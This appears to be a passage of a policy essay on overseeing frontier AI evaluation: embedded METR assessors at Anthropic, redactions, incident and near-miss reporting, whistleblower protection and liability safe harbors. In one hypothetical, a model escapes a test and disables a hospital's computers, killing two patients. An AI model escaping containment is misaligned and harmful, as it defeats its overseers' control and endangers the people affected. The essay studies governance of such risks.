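Outside assessors who work at a company can hear about doubts before anything goes wrong. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company gave six METR staff access similar to its employees' in October 2026, and compares these staff to the examiners whom regulators station in banks. It also says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish.

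Anthropic can't veto METR's reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require redactions (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). METR may say whether Anthropic required any redactions and whether METR's findings depend heavily on the redacted material. Under similar terms, OpenAI's four embedded assessors publish independently, but the company can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

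The first results appeared on November 5 in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The assessors agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This assessment helps correct the false certainty that a yes-or-no threshold can produce, and staff who had approved the models would have found it awkward to write.

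METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR shared its overall conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. By contrast, in a pilot earlier that year with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report noted, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The later study went deeper into one company's secrets, and deeper access may simply produce more that the company won't let anyone publish.

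A committee of the British Parliament asked to see the full study. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day and asked for a copy in confidence by December 11, arguing that commercial secrecy is a reason not to publish something, but not to withhold it from a committee that can keep it private. That seems right, and aviation investigators have a similar arrangement for manufacturers' designs.

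An assessor's private opinion may be better than the company's, but if it stays secret, nobody outside can check whether the assessor is overconfident. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgment. Cotra also argues that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature because they seldom make claims precise enough to confirm or refute.

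Embedded assessors address overconfidence fairly well and partly address hidden uncertainty. They can see drafts, ask about missing tests and give a worried evaluator someone else to tell. But no law seems to protect what that evaluator tells them in the way English law protects a nurse, and the assessors may publish it. Assessors are also unlikely to correct excessive caution, because they get no credit when a harmless model is released sooner and would share the blame for a dangerous one.

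### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI published its proposals for American states and the EU on September 18, 2026, two months after the break-in. It wants companies to report near misses, as well as incidents that happen during training, testing and internal use. It also wants independent investigations of the most serious cases, more reliable ways to establish which AI agent did something, and rules on which data companies must keep. Companies would have to plan how to fix each failure, and somebody would check that they did it and share the lessons with the rest of the industry. Finally, GovAI recommends trying out safe harbors, which are legal promises that prompt, candid reporting will not be used against the reporter, within limits.

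Incident regimes would be better if they covered internal tests. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) treated advanced AI as a danger to national security as serious as nuclear power, but its mandatory regime would have started only after deployment, so it would have missed the Hugging Face break-in.

Near misses are valuable partly because they are so common. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82 percent of reported incidents caused no harm and less than 1 percent caused major harm. By another estimate, there are up to 300 near misses for every harmful event. Suppose an AI company has one harmful incident every two years and 150 near misses a year, and a new safeguard cuts both by 30 percent. If the company counted only harmful incidents, it would need about 150 years of data from each of the periods before and after the safeguard to distinguish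 the improvement from chance by two standard deviations. If it counted near misses, six months of data from each period would be enough.

That calculation holds only if staff stay as willing to report as before, so people who report near misses need some protection. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if nobody could obtain the reports for a lawsuit. It is plausible that protection would increase reporting, though the survey measured what physicians said they would do rather than what they did.

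A company would find it harder to influence an independent investigator than its own staff. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, has proposed a dedicated agency for AI incidents, alongside mandatory, voluntary and public reporting. Such an agency could examine overconfident decisions, as the aviation board does. It would need people who understand the newest models, and most of those people work for AI companies or hope to work for them.

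GovAI's proposals would help most with hidden uncertainty and somewhat with overconfidence. They would do little about excessive caution, because companies would not have to report holding back a harmless model for months. Regulators could ask for these reports too, since companies already know which alerts proved false and how long each one stopped work.

### What whistleblower laws protect

SB 53 also bars companies from retaliating against employees who report dangers, if those employees are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. That includes most in-house evaluators. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power over the problem. Large developers must offer an anonymous reporting channel and give the person who used it monthly updates. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal,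 the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

To be protected, an employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people. Evaluators' doubts tend to be vaguer, such as a sense that a model "felt" slightly off, and fall well short of that standard. This requirement may even give evaluators who want protection a reason to call a vague worry a specific danger.

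The law doesn't list journalists or outside assessors among the people an employee can safely tell. Because it protects employees, it probably doesn't cover an assessor from another organization who works on site. The EU's whistleblower directive, which has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, is broader. It covers contractors and, in some circumstances, protects people who go to the press.

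Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers, argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the October dismissals at OpenAI show the danger of self-policing. The facts of those dismissals are still in dispute, but the argument does not depend on whether OpenAI retaliated, because the danger exists whenever a company alone decides whether a conversation was a warning or a leak.

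### Who pays when candor is protected

Suppose a model escapes from a test and disables a hospital's computers, and two patients die. A month earlier, an engineer had reported a near miss with the same cause, and the company had done nothing. The families' lawyer would want that report more than any other document. The families may lose their case if a safe harbor keeps the report out of court, but allowing it as evidence may discourage the next engineer from reporting a near miss.

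The effect of a safe harbor depends on what it covers. A narrow one would stop the lawyer from using the report but not the computer logs, earlier test results or witnesses, much as families can use the facts from a crash investigation. A broad one would free the company from liability for the deaths because it had reported the problem. The hospital and the families would then bear the cost of someone else's experiment, and the company could use reporting as an inexpensive way to protect itself from liability.

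*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the think tank IAPS, favors protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting system, with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. That protection could be quite narrow, depending on how a court read "arises from". The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) is warier of protecting companies from liability. It examines a proposal in which a government body would test models before release but could not block them, and it treats liability for severe harm, with "no blanket safe harbor", as the backstop. If a regulator can't stop a release, the prospect of paying for the damage may be the strongest remaining restraint on the company.

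Confidential testimony has a drawback even when it doesn't affect liability. A mother whose baby died in an English hospital may learn what went wrong with the system but never read what the midwife said. Patients' groups reasonably objected to confidentiality for this reason. Hospitals have hidden errors from families before, and those families would have to trust the health service again.

An appealing compromise is to make the company liable and protect the individual. The company set the deadline, earned the revenue and can afford to compensate victims. An evaluator has neither that control nor that money, but knows which test was rushed. Victims' families could sue the company, while an engineer who reported a near miss would face no lawsuit, prosecution or professional penalty for an honest mistake. Reckless or dishonest staff would lose this protection, as they do in a just culture.

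In principle this reduces all three distortions, because the evaluator no longer has much to lose from a miss, a wrong call or a written doubt. But the evaluator works for the company that now has to pay. Suppose the company faces a 2 percent chance of a $100 million payout, an expected loss of $2 million. A better test that cost $500,000 and halved the risk would save it $1 million on average, so it should buy the test. But it could also tell evaluators that they will lose their bonuses or their jobs if there is an incident. This threat costs nothing in advance, and it brings back the fear that the law was supposed to remove.

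An English case shows that a firm's liability can be passed on to an employee. A truck driver called Lister accidentally reversed into his father, who worked for the same company. The company's insurers paid the father's damages, then sued the son in the company's name to get the money back. In 1957 the House of Lords ruled for the insurers by three votes to two. The result was so unpopular that British insurers agreed not to bring such claims unless there was collusion or willful misconduct.

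Prosecutors can also end up focusing on one employee. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA about the 737 MAX. The only person to stand trial was Mark Forkner, the plane's former chief technical pilot. The evidence included chat messages in which he told a colleague that a new system was behaving strangely in a simulator. His lawyers called him a scapegoat, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. An AI evaluator who followed the trial might well conclude that it is safer not to mention a model's strange behavior in messages to colleagues.

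Wei and Heim also cite research showing that firms worried about litigation may deliberately keep fewer records. Protecting individual employees doesn't solve this, because their notes can still cost the employer a lot of money in a lawsuit. GovAI's rules on which data to keep would help if they covered evaluators' estimates and objections as well as computer logs.

Lawmakers could go further and forbid companies to dismiss staff or cut their pay over an honest error that they had promptly reported, with an outside body deciding whether the error was honest. This would be easy to enforce against a dismissal the week after a disaster, but much harder against a manager who quietly gives the next important evaluation to somebody else. AI companies could also make the promise themselves, in employment contracts, as the British insurers did without waiting for a new law. None of the leading AI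 companies seems to have published such a promise.
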